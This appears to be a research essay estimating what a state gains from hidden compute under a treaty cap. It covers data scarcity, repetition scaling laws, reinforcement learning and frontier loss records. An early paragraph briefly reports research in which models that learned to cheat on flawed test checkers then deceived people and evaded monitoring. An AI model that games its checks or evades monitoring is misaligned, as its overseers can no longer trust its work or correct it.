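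He and colleagues found that training on too many generated tasks can make a model worse. Harm began at about 3.4 generated tasks per real one, and at about 9.4 generated environments per real one. If the task ratio held generally, a state with 53,000 real problems could train on about 230,000 in total before harm began, fewer than either estimate above for 14,000-token attempts. But the ratio depends on how good the generator is, and the gains in *Endless Terminals* came from generated tasks alone, so 3.4 is better treated as a warning than as a fixed limit.

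The difficulty of scoring answers reliably limits the supply of training material for reinforcement learning more than the number of tasks does. A computer can test a program or check a numerical answer in seconds, but the quality of a strategy or a scientific proposal is harder to score. A developer can train another model to judge such work, but this takes compute and can introduce errors. A model trained against a faulty checker learns to exploit the fault. 极客慢生活 cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

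The number of tasks needed also depends on how answers are scored. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used a judging model to train on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat requests. The first 1,000 raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 76.4%, and all 5,000 raised it only to 79.2%. The score for open-ended answers rose from 34.8 with 1,000 requests to 61.2 with 5,000 and showed no sign of levelling off. The larger sets also received more training, so part of that gain came from compute.

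A covert project is therefore least likely to run short of tasks in programming and mathematics, which are also among the fields where good text is scarcest.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Compute spent on answers needs no training data at all. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, a hundred independent tries give it a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once. The state also needs a way to recognise the right answer, so repeated sampling works best in the same fields as reinforcement learning.

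Real gains from repeated tries are smaller because the model has almost no chance of solving some problems. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model solved 3.8% of problems on a single try and 34% within 1,024 tries. If each problem had a 3.8% chance of being solved on each try, 1,024 tries would solve practically all of them.

At the rate per chip calculated above, 10,000 hidden chips running a 91-billion-parameter model could produce about 13 million answers a day, each 14,000 tokens long. With that daily output, the project could make a thousand attempts at each of 13,000 problems, or use much longer reasoning on fewer problems.

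The benefits of reinforcement learning and repeated attempts overlap. Cheng and colleagues usually found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one try but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that it clearly raised success on one try but barely changed success within 16 tries for the larger models. A state that can make many attempts and check them therefore gains less from reinforcement learning than the one-try scores suggest, and multiplying the two gains together would overstate their combined benefit.

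Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that laws built around pretraining scale would miss improvements from longer reasoning. A compute cap also misses them, whether or not a state complies. Under MIRI's draft, permitted developers could apparently use longer reasoning on their declared chips. Hidden chips would let a cheater use more of it, but a permitted developer with the same model and as many chips would have the same abilities.

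### The dependence on a good pretrained model

All these gains start from a pretrained model, and pretraining needs text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the OpenAI post Kaplan was replying to, Pachocki (2026) argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If this is right, a shortage of text would also limit what a state could gain later from reinforcement learning.

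The chess experiments of Shen and colleagues give the best evidence for the objection. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Their law for the share of puzzles solved is

R = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each further tenfold increase in C. Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

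A shortage of training text could reduce both a model's score before reinforcement learning and the rate at which reinforcement learning improves it. When Shen and colleagues divided a small compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning, most of it had to go to pretraining, because a weak model gained too little from reinforcement learning. As budgets grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, reaching about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

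Reinforcement learning may do more than bring out what pretraining has already taught. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, although it also reinforced wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer approaches per question, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, but 13% of its answers took an approach absent from the original model's 16 attempts. Some of these approaches may not be new, since 16 attempts could miss approaches that the original model rarely used.

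However, a cheating state does not have to pretrain the model itself, because many models above MIRI's cap are already free to download. A state that starts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, benefits from that model's 33 trillion training tokens without collecting any text, and can use its whole surplus for reinforcement learning. Even if every such model disappeared, the treaty would still permit new models up to the cap.

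This reply is strong for the first large gain, since o1 and R1-Zero needed only a fraction of the compute used to train their starting models, but it is weaker for very large surpluses. If the starting model is fixed, the state can lengthen the model's attempts and add new tasks, but it cannot use a larger model, which raised the ceiling most in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues. A larger model would need new pretraining, so the limits on text would apply again, though their effect might be mild. In the harsh example, using a tenfold surplus for a larger model left the loss only 0.007 higher than it would have been with ample text. Under the first term of the chess law, such a small difference should have little effect on performance after reinforcement learning. The second term is harder to judge, because Shen and colleagues did not test whether repeated tokens speed up later learning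 as much as fresh ones.

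## A worked estimate of what a given surplus buys

The calculation below converts a tenfold surplus into effective compute, then into points on an index of AI capability. It is original but uses published constants. Even the first digit of some results is uncertain, because nobody has trained models at most of the scales involved and the scaling laws come from groups that used different text and settings.

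The value of the surplus depends on how much the permitted run already repeats its training text. The table gives three cases in terms of C*, the compute of the largest run that needs no repeated text.

| Case | Permitted run | Cap, with 33 trillion unique tokens | Cap, with 1.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh text remains | Up to a tenth of C* | up to 3.3 × 10^25 | up to 10^23 |
| All text used once | C* | 3.3 × 10^26 | 10^24 |
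| Four epochs already | 16 to 19 times C* | 5 to 6 × 10^27 | 1.6 to 1.9 × 10^25 |

A state with a modern corpus is well inside the first case under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It reaches the four-epoch case only if the treaty permits runs about ten times larger than the largest known run.

### Fresh text remains

With enough fresh text, a tenfold surplus is worth ten times the permitted run by definition. The state makes the model and the amount of text each √10, or 3.16, times larger. In the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues use, the penalties for limited size and limited text are equal at the best split and have the same exponent, so both shrink to

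3.16^(−0.353) ≈ 0.667

of their former value. The avoidable loss, meaning the part above the floor E, therefore falls by a third. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would go from about 0.142 to 0.094. In general, avoidable loss falls as compute to the power −0.176.

The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give almost the same answer, 34%. The exponents that Chai and Xiong fitted to their single-epoch runs, 0.305 for model size and 0.188 for text, imply a fall of only 23%. The exponents therefore matter more for predicting the loss than for estimating effective compute, which compares two losses under the same law.

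### All the text used once

Suppose the permitted run makes one pass over everything the state has. An even split of the surplus gives a model 3.16 times larger, trained for 3.16 epochs. The number of repeats and the excess model size are then both 2.16, and the effective-data law gives

effective data = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−2.16/15.39)) ≈ 3.02

effective size = 1 + 5.31 × (1 − e^(−2.16/5.31)) ≈ 2.78

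as multiples of the permitted run. The text penalty falls to 0.677 of its former value and the size penalty to 0.698. Since the two start out equal, the avoidable loss falls to their average, 0.688. A run with unlimited fresh text would reach the same loss with

0.688^(−1/0.176) ≈ 8.4

times the permitted compute. The tenfold surplus keeps more than four fifths of its value. The amount of text drops out of the calculation because the two exponents are equal, so the answer is the same for 2 trillion tokens as for 30 trillion.

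Near the best point, the split of the surplus between more epochs and a larger model hardly matters. Training for 3.6 epochs with a model 2.8 times larger raises the figure only to 8.5. Putting the whole surplus into a larger model would cut the figure to 4.2, because under this law the returns to model size fall steeply once a model is oversized.

The discount for oversized models is the weakest part of the law. If these models lost almost no value, as Lovelace and colleagues found when refitting the same runs, an even split would be worth 9.5 times the permitted run. The version that uses the exact geometric sum gives 7.2 times at its best split.

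The simple overfitting penalty gives only 3.1 for an even split, but 7.1 for a single pass with a model ten times larger. So each law that gives a low estimate for one use of the surplus gives a higher estimate for the other, and a state that tests both uses on small models should get at least 7.

### How much more compute still helps

The point where a surplus stops being useful has to come from the fitted surface of Chai and Xiong, because the effective-data law never shows loss rising. With 500 million unique tokens, the best number of epochs grows as compute to the power 0.47, and the loss stops improving at 5.3 epochs. If the permitted run already takes e epochs, the surplus that still lowers the loss is

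useful surplus = (5.3/e)^(1/0.47)

For a single-pass run that is 35, and for a four-epoch run 1.8.

These figures show how much compute a state can use, but the last part of it improves the model very little. Let T be the avoidable loss a run would have with fresh text, and P the extra loss from repetition. Along the best path, T falls as compute to the power −0.176, while P grows roughly in proportion to compute because it depends on the number of repeats multiplied by the size of the model. At the turning point, another 1% of compute lowers T by as much as it raises P, so P is about 15% of T. A run at that point does only as well as a fresh-text run with 46% of its compute, so using 35 times C* gives the same result as using about 16 times C* with fresh text.

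The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. The last column gives the effective-data law's value for a tenfold surplus, split evenly.

| Epochs in the permitted run | Useful surplus | Value of that useful surplus | Tenfold surplus, effective-data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35x | 16x | 8.4x |
| 2 | 8x | 3.8x | 6.3x |
| 3 | 3.4x | 1.8x | 5.1x |
| 4 | 1.8x | 1.2x | 4.2x |

The two approaches agree when the permitted run uses its text only once, but diverge when it repeats text. In the single-pass case, a tenfold surplus stays well short of the turning point and is worth about 8.7 times the permitted run on Chai and Xiong's surface. Replacing 0.176 with 0.116, the value implied by Chai and Xiong's own exponents, barely changes the third column.

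The columns based on Chai and Xiong use results from models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained without weight decay. A permitted run of four epochs over 33 trillion tokens would train a model nearly 20,000 times larger than the biggest of these. The turning point also varied within the experiments. With 1.5 billion unique tokens, it came at 6.1 epochs or later, which raises the useful surplus of a four-epoch run from 1.8 to at least 2.4. The effect of repetition also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates. In a side test with a 59-million-parameter model, four epochs raised the loss by 0.011 bits per byte with the optimiser used in the main experiments and by 0.005 with AdamW, a common alternative.

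### Four epochs already

Taken at face value, the last row of the table means that a state with ten times the permitted compute could use only 1.8 times the permitted amount to lower the loss. The rest would have no use in pretraining, and effective compute would rise by about 20%. Data scarcity would then remove most of the value of cheating.

That is too pessimistic for a competent state. If strong weight decay cuts the penalty on Chai and Xiong's surface by 70%, as it did for Lovelace and colleagues, the turning point moves from 35 to about 88 times C*, at roughly eight epochs. If both the permitted developer and the cheater use it, the useful surplus rises from 1.8 to 4.6, and its value rises from 1.2 to 2.3. A value of 2.3 is a reasonable central estimate for the four-epoch case, because a developer who already repeats text four times has good reason to tune weight decay.

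The effective-data law gives 4.2, or 7.7 if oversized models keep their full value. With an even split, the covert run would need 12.6 epochs, and the law leaves out the harm that appears at around that number, so both figures are better treated as optimistic. A state could avoid most of that harm by training a much larger model for fewer epochs. In the experiments of Lovelace and colleagues, this kept working up to about 270 times C*, and a tenfold surplus over a four-epoch run comes to between 160 and 190 times C*. But at 33 trillion tokens, a single-pass run with that much compute would need a model with more parameters than training tokens, which nobody has tested at any useful scale.

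### Very large surpluses

The same steps apply to the 4,300-fold surplus that 500,000 H100-equivalents could supply in 100 days under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. With 33 trillion unique tokens, the state can expand training compute about 330-fold before it repeats any data. The remaining 13-fold expansion repeats data, starting from a single-pass run, and is worth a factor of 10.4 under the effective-data law. The surplus is therefore worth about 3,400 times the permitted run, or four fifths of the surplus's nominal size.

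With only 1.8 trillion tokens, the permitted run has already used all the text once. The 4,300-fold surplus is then worth a factor of 94 under the effective-data law and 16 under Chai and Xiong's surface. An eighteenfold difference in text changes the value of the same hidden chips by a factor of 36 to 210, so an analyst who doesn't know what text a state holds can't say much about the value of a surplus this large.

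### Adding better recipes and new data

Most training improvements also help the permitted developer, so only the difference between the two runs counts towards the value of cheating. In the single-pass case, for instance, strong weight decay in both runs raises the value of a tenfold surplus from about 8.7 to 9.6 on Chai and Xiong's surface. The permitted run barely changes because it repeats no data.

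Some training recipes help only when the data is repeated many times. Chai and Xiong varied how they split repeated text into tokens, so the model saw the same words in different pieces. This raised the loss at four epochs and below, but lowered it by 0.022 bits per byte at eight epochs and by 0.154 at 16. A covert run that stops at five epochs would gain nothing from this method.

Rewriting the training text could help more. In the small experiments described earlier, it extended the useful range of compute about eightfold. If both sides rewrite their text and the gain carries over to large models, the permitted run in the four-epoch case is much less limited by data, and a tenfold surplus is worth about 6 times the permitted run. This figure assumes no strong weight decay, because the gains from the two methods overlap.

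Text that only the cheating state holds improves only the covert run. The discounted estimate for a very large country was a 1.4- to 3-fold increase in C*. With that increase, a tenfold surplus is worth 3.2 to 6.5 times the permitted run in the four-epoch case with strong weight decay. With unlimited secret text, it would be worth about 11 times the permitted run. This is more than the surplus itself because only the permitted run would still lose value to repetition. In the single-pass case, repetition removes only a small part of the surplus, and new text can restore no more than that.

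Estimates of software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, can also lead to double counting. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that this requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and counts better data as part of the improvement. Changing the statistical assumptions could move some estimates by close to a factor of ten. If an analyst gives the cheater a multiplier for software progress, it already includes better filtering and probably some rewriting, so the analyst should not add these as separate gains.

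### From effective compute to capability

Two recent sources estimate how training compute relates to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, and their estimates differ by more than half.

The larger slope comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They regressed index scores on the natural logarithm of training compute across many models and found a slope of about 6.5 points per unit. A tenfold increase in compute is 2.30 units, or about 15 points. They describe the relation as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, but note that there is little compute data for models released since 2024.

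*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) makes a narrower comparison. It scores 179 models with the method behind the index, then measures how scores rise with compute within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with a single training recipe. The average slope is 0.168 of the paper's score units per unit of the natural logarithm of compute.

Converting those units into index points takes two reference models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to match the ECI. Ho and colleagues score the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so one of their units is about 24 index points.

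| Source of the slope | Index points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|
| Across many models (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15 |
| LLaMA 2 family | 11 |
| LLaMA family | 9.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 6.6 |
| Average of the three families | 9.2 |

Using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reference would raise the last four rows by about a quarter.

The average within families is the better central value here because it measures the effect of adding compute to a given recipe, which is what a covert surplus does. Across all models, those with more compute also tend to be newer and to have better algorithms and data, so the regression probably overstates the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work. The figure of 15 is a sensible upper value, and the LLaMA 3.1 slope is a sensible lower one, though Ho and colleagues themselves regard it with suspicion.

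A tenfold surplus is therefore worth about 9 index points if text is ample, and about 8.5 if it starts from a single pass over the text. The top three models scored 166, 164 and 162 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, so 8.5 points is about twice the gap between first and third place.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At that rate, a lead of 8.5 points is about seven months of progress. The lead would last longer under a treaty that slowed the permitted developers.

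Ho and colleagues also relate their scores to the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. By their formula, a surplus worth 8.4 times the permitted run lets a model complete tasks about 3.7 times as long. The formula fits fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length.

All these slopes are provisional. A commenter discussing Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noted that little compute data exists for closed models, especially recent ones. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index changed to a Bayesian method in November 2026, after both groups had estimated their slopes.

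### Adding reinforcement learning

Effective compute leaves out reinforcement learning, so the estimate must add its contribution in index points and take the compute for it from the same budget. MIRI's draft limits post-training to a tenth of the compute allowed for pretraining. A state with ten times the permitted pretraining compute could use one permitted run's worth for reinforcement learning, which is ten times the legal amount, and keep nine for pretraining. The reduction in pretraining alone loses about 0.4 index points.

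The best guide to the gain is the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, which used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI scores the two models at 142.7 and 147.1, a difference of 4.4 points. Ho and colleagues' scores imply a difference of 5.5 points, and the scores attributed to Anthropic imply 6.5. OpenAI probably made other improvements between the two models, so these figures probably overstate the gain from reinforcement learning alone. If the permitted run has already reached the flat part of the S-shaped curve, the gain is close to zero. A range of 0 to 6 points covers both possibilities.

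This sum excludes the earlier jump from GPT-4o to o1 because a permitted developer could obtain most of it legally. Adding the full 4 to 6 points to an estimate based on the slope of 15 could count some of the gain from reasoning training twice, because a regression across all models may already include some of it.

When text is scarce, spending surplus compute on reinforcement learning takes nothing away from pretraining. In the four-epoch case with the ordinary recipe, the surplus is 8.2 of the ten permitted runs' worth of compute. If the treaty kept the same ratio between its two limits, this surplus would be 82 times the legal amount of post-training compute. Using it would add about 8 points if each tenfold increase added 4.4 points, and far less if the curve had flattened.

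The index probably overstates how general such a gain would be. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, has been faster since reasoning models arrived. A fourth measure, in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it covered only about a year of models from before then.

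### Results and the inputs that matter most

The table gives the estimates for a tenfold surplus. The estimates in index points use the slope of 9.2, and their ranges combine the extreme slopes with the extreme values of effective compute. Index points convert to months at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Case | Effective compute | Index points from pretraining | Months of progress | Task length | Reinforcement learning adds |
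|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh text remains | 10x | 9.2 (6.6 to 15) | 8 | 4.2x | 0 to 6 points |
| All text used once | 8.4x (7 to 9.6) | 8.5 (5.6 to 15) | 7 | 3.7x | 0 to 6 points |
| Four epochs already | 2.3x (1.2 to 7.7) | 3.3 (0.5 to 13) | 3 | 1.7x | 0 to 8 points |

In the first two cases, the slope of the index causes most of the uncertainty. Even if analysts agreed about the effects of repeated text, they still wouldn't know whether the surplus was worth 6 points or 15. The four-epoch case is sensitive to many more inputs. The next table starts from its central estimate, 2.3 times the permitted run, or 3.3 points, and changes one input at a time while holding the cap fixed.

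| Input changed | Effective compute | Index points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion unique tokens instead of 33 trillion | 8.9x | 8.7 |
| 16.5 trillion unique tokens | 1.0x | 0 |
| No weight decay in either run | 1.2x | 0.7 |
| Effective-data law, published constants | 4.2x | 5.7 |
| Effective-data law, oversized models keep full value | 7.7x | 8.2 |
| Both sides rewrite their text successfully, without weight decay | 6x | 7.3 |
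| Secret text triples C* for the cheater alone | 6.5x | 7.5 |
| Slope of 15 points per tenfold compute | 2.3x | 5.4 |
| Slope of 6.6 points per tenfold compute | 2.3x | 2.4 |

The supply of text has the largest effect. Tripling it almost removes the protection that scarcity gives, and halving it makes the surplus useless for pretraining. Both amounts are within the uncertainty about how much text a state could collect. An analyst would therefore do better to find out how many unique tokens the permitted developers use, and how often they already repeat them, before refining any of the scaling laws.

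## Testing the estimate against the record of frontier models

The largest known training runs are already near the scale that would exhaust a modern corpus. If the worked estimate is roughly right, a shortage of text could already be affecting the leading developers, so the record of their models is a way to check the estimate.

The record of frontier models could reveal heavy repetition of training text, but not the start of it. Ten times the compute lowers the avoidable loss by 33% with ample text and by 31% for a developer that has used all its text once. That difference would be too small to distinguish from the effects of other changes between one model and the next. For a developer already at four epochs, the central estimate is a reduction of only 14%.

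### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, meaning its models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these losses for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a web page of notes on that model, say the company uses its internal code because it knows the code is not on the web, so a model can't do well by memorising it.

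GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). By late 2026, OpenAI had reached losses below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further large gains in ability between 0.70 and 0.68.

Most of the fall in loss came in a few months. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the record and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss had hardly moved in the years before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As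 Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but was little better on this measure, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

Raschka (2026) concludes from the record that pre-training is still not plateauing. He is clearly right for 2026, but a steady increase in compute cannot explain the acceleration. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining avoidable loss, so with steady growth the loss falls by less each year. New human text cannot explain the acceleration either, because if the stock of web text grew by 10% a year, the penalty for limited text would shrink by only about 3% a year. Something else must have changed at OpenAI around the start of 2026.

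### Why the fall sped up

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining in that time. On gw's account, the company fixed the problem, applied the accumulated research, and then used a backlog of idle compute in several quick steps. The timing fits this account, since about five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months. gw does not claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat.

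The main alternative to gw's account is that pretraining research has become faster, perhaps because AI systems now do part of it. The next year of data should help to distinguish the two explanations. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has worked through the backlog and caught up, whereas faster research would keep it falling steeply.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's Capability Index show no break in early 2026 to match the one in loss. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest this is because models also differ in how well they use a long output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but most benchmarks let it write many tokens before it answers. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of long outputs before 2026, and mainly in prediction afterwards, the indexes could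 have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its research notes get less review than its reports.

The backlog explanation is the more worrying one when considering a covert project, because it implies that a developer with unused compute gained a great deal when it finally used it. But OpenAI applied two years of better methods at the same time, so compute can't account for the whole gain.

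### What Anthropic's record adds

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, in reply to OpenAI's. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. Each company tests its models on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

In an update that Techkoll reports, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

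This comparison is the best evidence in either record on whether text was running out. Both companies could draw on much the same public web. If a general shortage of text had caused OpenAI's flat years, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too, unless its runs were so much smaller that it still had unused text. A cause specific to OpenAI is more likely, as gw supposes. Text was therefore probably not the main limit on leading developers up to 2025, although the comparison can't rule out a mild effect.

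Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, as comparing GPT-4o with o3 illustrates. According to Lorica's summary of the argument, such a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning and give them time to find better ways to train. But Kaplan accepts that loss predicts well how strong a model will be after pretraining, and effective compute uses loss only for that purpose.

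Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much of recent progress is not explained by lower loss. He took 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss.

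The other half allows a rough check on the conversion from compute to capability. If lower loss accounts for the remaining 6.4 points a year, the worked estimate's slope of 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute implies that effective compute grew about fivefold a year, which is believable for bigger runs and better pretraining together. But the estimate's lowest and highest slopes imply about ninefold and 2.7-fold growth, which are also believable, so the check barely narrows the range.

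### What the loss figures leave out

OpenAI's record gives a date and a loss for each model. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead of dates, and an analyst would also want the number of unique tokens and epochs. Without these figures, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fall in loss in 2026 came from compute, data and methods respectively.

The change in loss cannot even be converted into effective compute, because the conversion depends on an unknown floor, the loss a perfect model would still have on this particular code. The table shows how much compute it would have taken, with ample fresh text, to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 for several possible floors. It assumes that avoidable loss, the part above the floor, is proportional to compute to the power −0.176, a rule that comes from web text and may not hold for code.

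| Assumed floor | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6x |
| 0.3 | 4.5x |
| 0.5 | 12x |
| 0.6 | 36x |
| 0.65 | about 100x |

The same fall could therefore be a modest step or an enormous one. OpenAI expects its models to reach 0.68, so it evidently believes the floor is lower, but every row of the table is consistent with that.

GPT-4.5 gives weak evidence that training text was scarce. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* mention a convention that each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a version would be about tenfold. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, about 0.034 below GPT-4. When text is ample, ten times the compute should remove a third of the avoidable loss. If GPT-4.5 achieved that, the floor would be about 0.81, but later models have already gone well below it. If GPT-4.5 removed only 14%, as the central estimate predicts for a developer at four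 epochs, the floor would be about 0.67, which fits the later models. However, the tenfold figure is a guess based on a name, and the later models may also have trained on more code, which would lower their loss on this test even if the supply of text stayed the same. Anthropic's steady progress over the same years is firmer evidence.

The choice of test causes further doubt. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. The newer method produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an uncorrected figure would understate the progress between those two models and make the flat years look flatter than they were. A missing correction would not affect the fall in 2026. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact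 of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov's results weaken this objection. He measured loss separately on code, web text and a mixture of other sources, and the three correlated strongly across his 19 models. But OpenAI's training mixture may have changed more than the mixtures for Ivanov's models did, and Raschka himself gives adjusting the share of code as an example of the routine work that still improves pretraining.

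### Whether progress came from data or from models

Patel and Han separated the contributions of better corpora and better model recipes, which OpenAI's record combines, but only for small models. In runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, they found that better corpora were worth 12.0 times the compute between 2019 and 2025, and better model recipes 3.7 times. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, since a loss measured on one corpus would favour models trained on similar text. The two kinds of progress hardly depended on each other, and simply adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

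The experiment provides little evidence about a developer that has run out of text, because none of the models tested had to train on the same text twice. The 2019 corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted had only about 9 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is still enough for a single-pass run of 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, more than twice the experiment's largest compute budget. The twelvefold gain therefore measures the benefit of better text when there is enough of it.

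Patel and Han doubt the gain would be as large at the frontier, where models have capacity to spare for poor text. They also think their comparison undervalues research on models. Much of that research made larger runs possible, rather than making a given run more efficient, by preventing training from becoming unstable or exhausting a chip's memory. Those problems do not arise in an experiment at 10^19 FLOP.

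Together, the two gains amount to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Epoch AI estimates software progress at several-fold a year. Post-training could explain part of the gap, as could methods that help only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture of experts might save only 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but make a run at 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

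A method that gets more efficient as runs grow would raise the value of a covert surplus, even if everyone knows of it. The covert run would gain more from the method than the permitted run would, so a tenfold surplus would be worth somewhat more than ten times the permitted run. The worked estimate omits this effect because it uses one scaling law for both runs. Davidson's remedy of comparing old and new methods at the same amount of compute would also help an analyst avoid mistaking the benefit of a larger run for an improvement in method.

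A hidden project could also select its training text better. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements by training models on different corpora and comparing the results. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed needs about seven hours for a run of 10^19 FLOP, so 10,000 hidden chips could do about 35,000 of these trials a day. MIRI's draft requires advance approval only for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so permitted developers could run the same trials unless the draft's restrictions on research prevented them.

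### When methods spread to a covert project

Plan A limits algorithms rather than compute because a hidden project can copy a method from a publication, a former employee or a stolen file, while every chip has to come from a factory. New legal methods therefore strengthen the hidden project too, whereas new legal data centres make it smaller by comparison. The scenario's defenders accept that a treaty limiting compute would be easier to enforce. Critics add that a very large legal stock of chips would be dangerous if the treaty collapsed, because its owners could quickly use it to build more capable models. One reader asked what would stop a hidden project from rediscovering the forbidden methods independently.

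Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) shows how much a good method can matter. Magic, a company without one of the very large clusters, matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the FLOP, or half a million dollars' worth of computing. With ten times that compute, it clearly outperformed every public base model on tests of loss. DeepSeek's run took close to 10^25 FLOP, so the larger of Magic's two runs took about 2 × 10^24, twice the cap in MIRI's draft. A cheating state with this method and no extra chips would be ahead of one with a tenfold surplus and ordinary methods.

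Magic's recipe probably uses less text as well as less compute. A model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP could process DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens only if it had no more than about one billion active parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would require less than a trillion tokens.

If both sides have a method that saves compute, a tenfold surplus is still about ten times the permitted run, although the cap then allows more capable models than its drafters intended. Methods that save text change the value of the surplus. The table starts from the central estimate for a permitted developer already at four epochs, with strong weight decay, and adds a method that makes each unique token count as two when the developer has to repeat text. This quadruples C*, the compute of the largest run that needs no repetition, while the cap stays the same.

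| Who has the method | Value of a tenfold surplus |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.3x |
| Permitted developers only | 2.1x |
| Both sides | 7.0x |
| The cheater only | 7.7x |

The value of covert compute depends almost entirely on whether the cheater has the method. The method helps the permitted run only a little, because at four epochs that run is not yet losing much to repetition. The covert run can use all of its surplus with the method, but at most about half without it. If the permitted run uses its text only once, the method matters far less, because a tenfold surplus with strong weight decay is already worth 9.6 times the permitted run.

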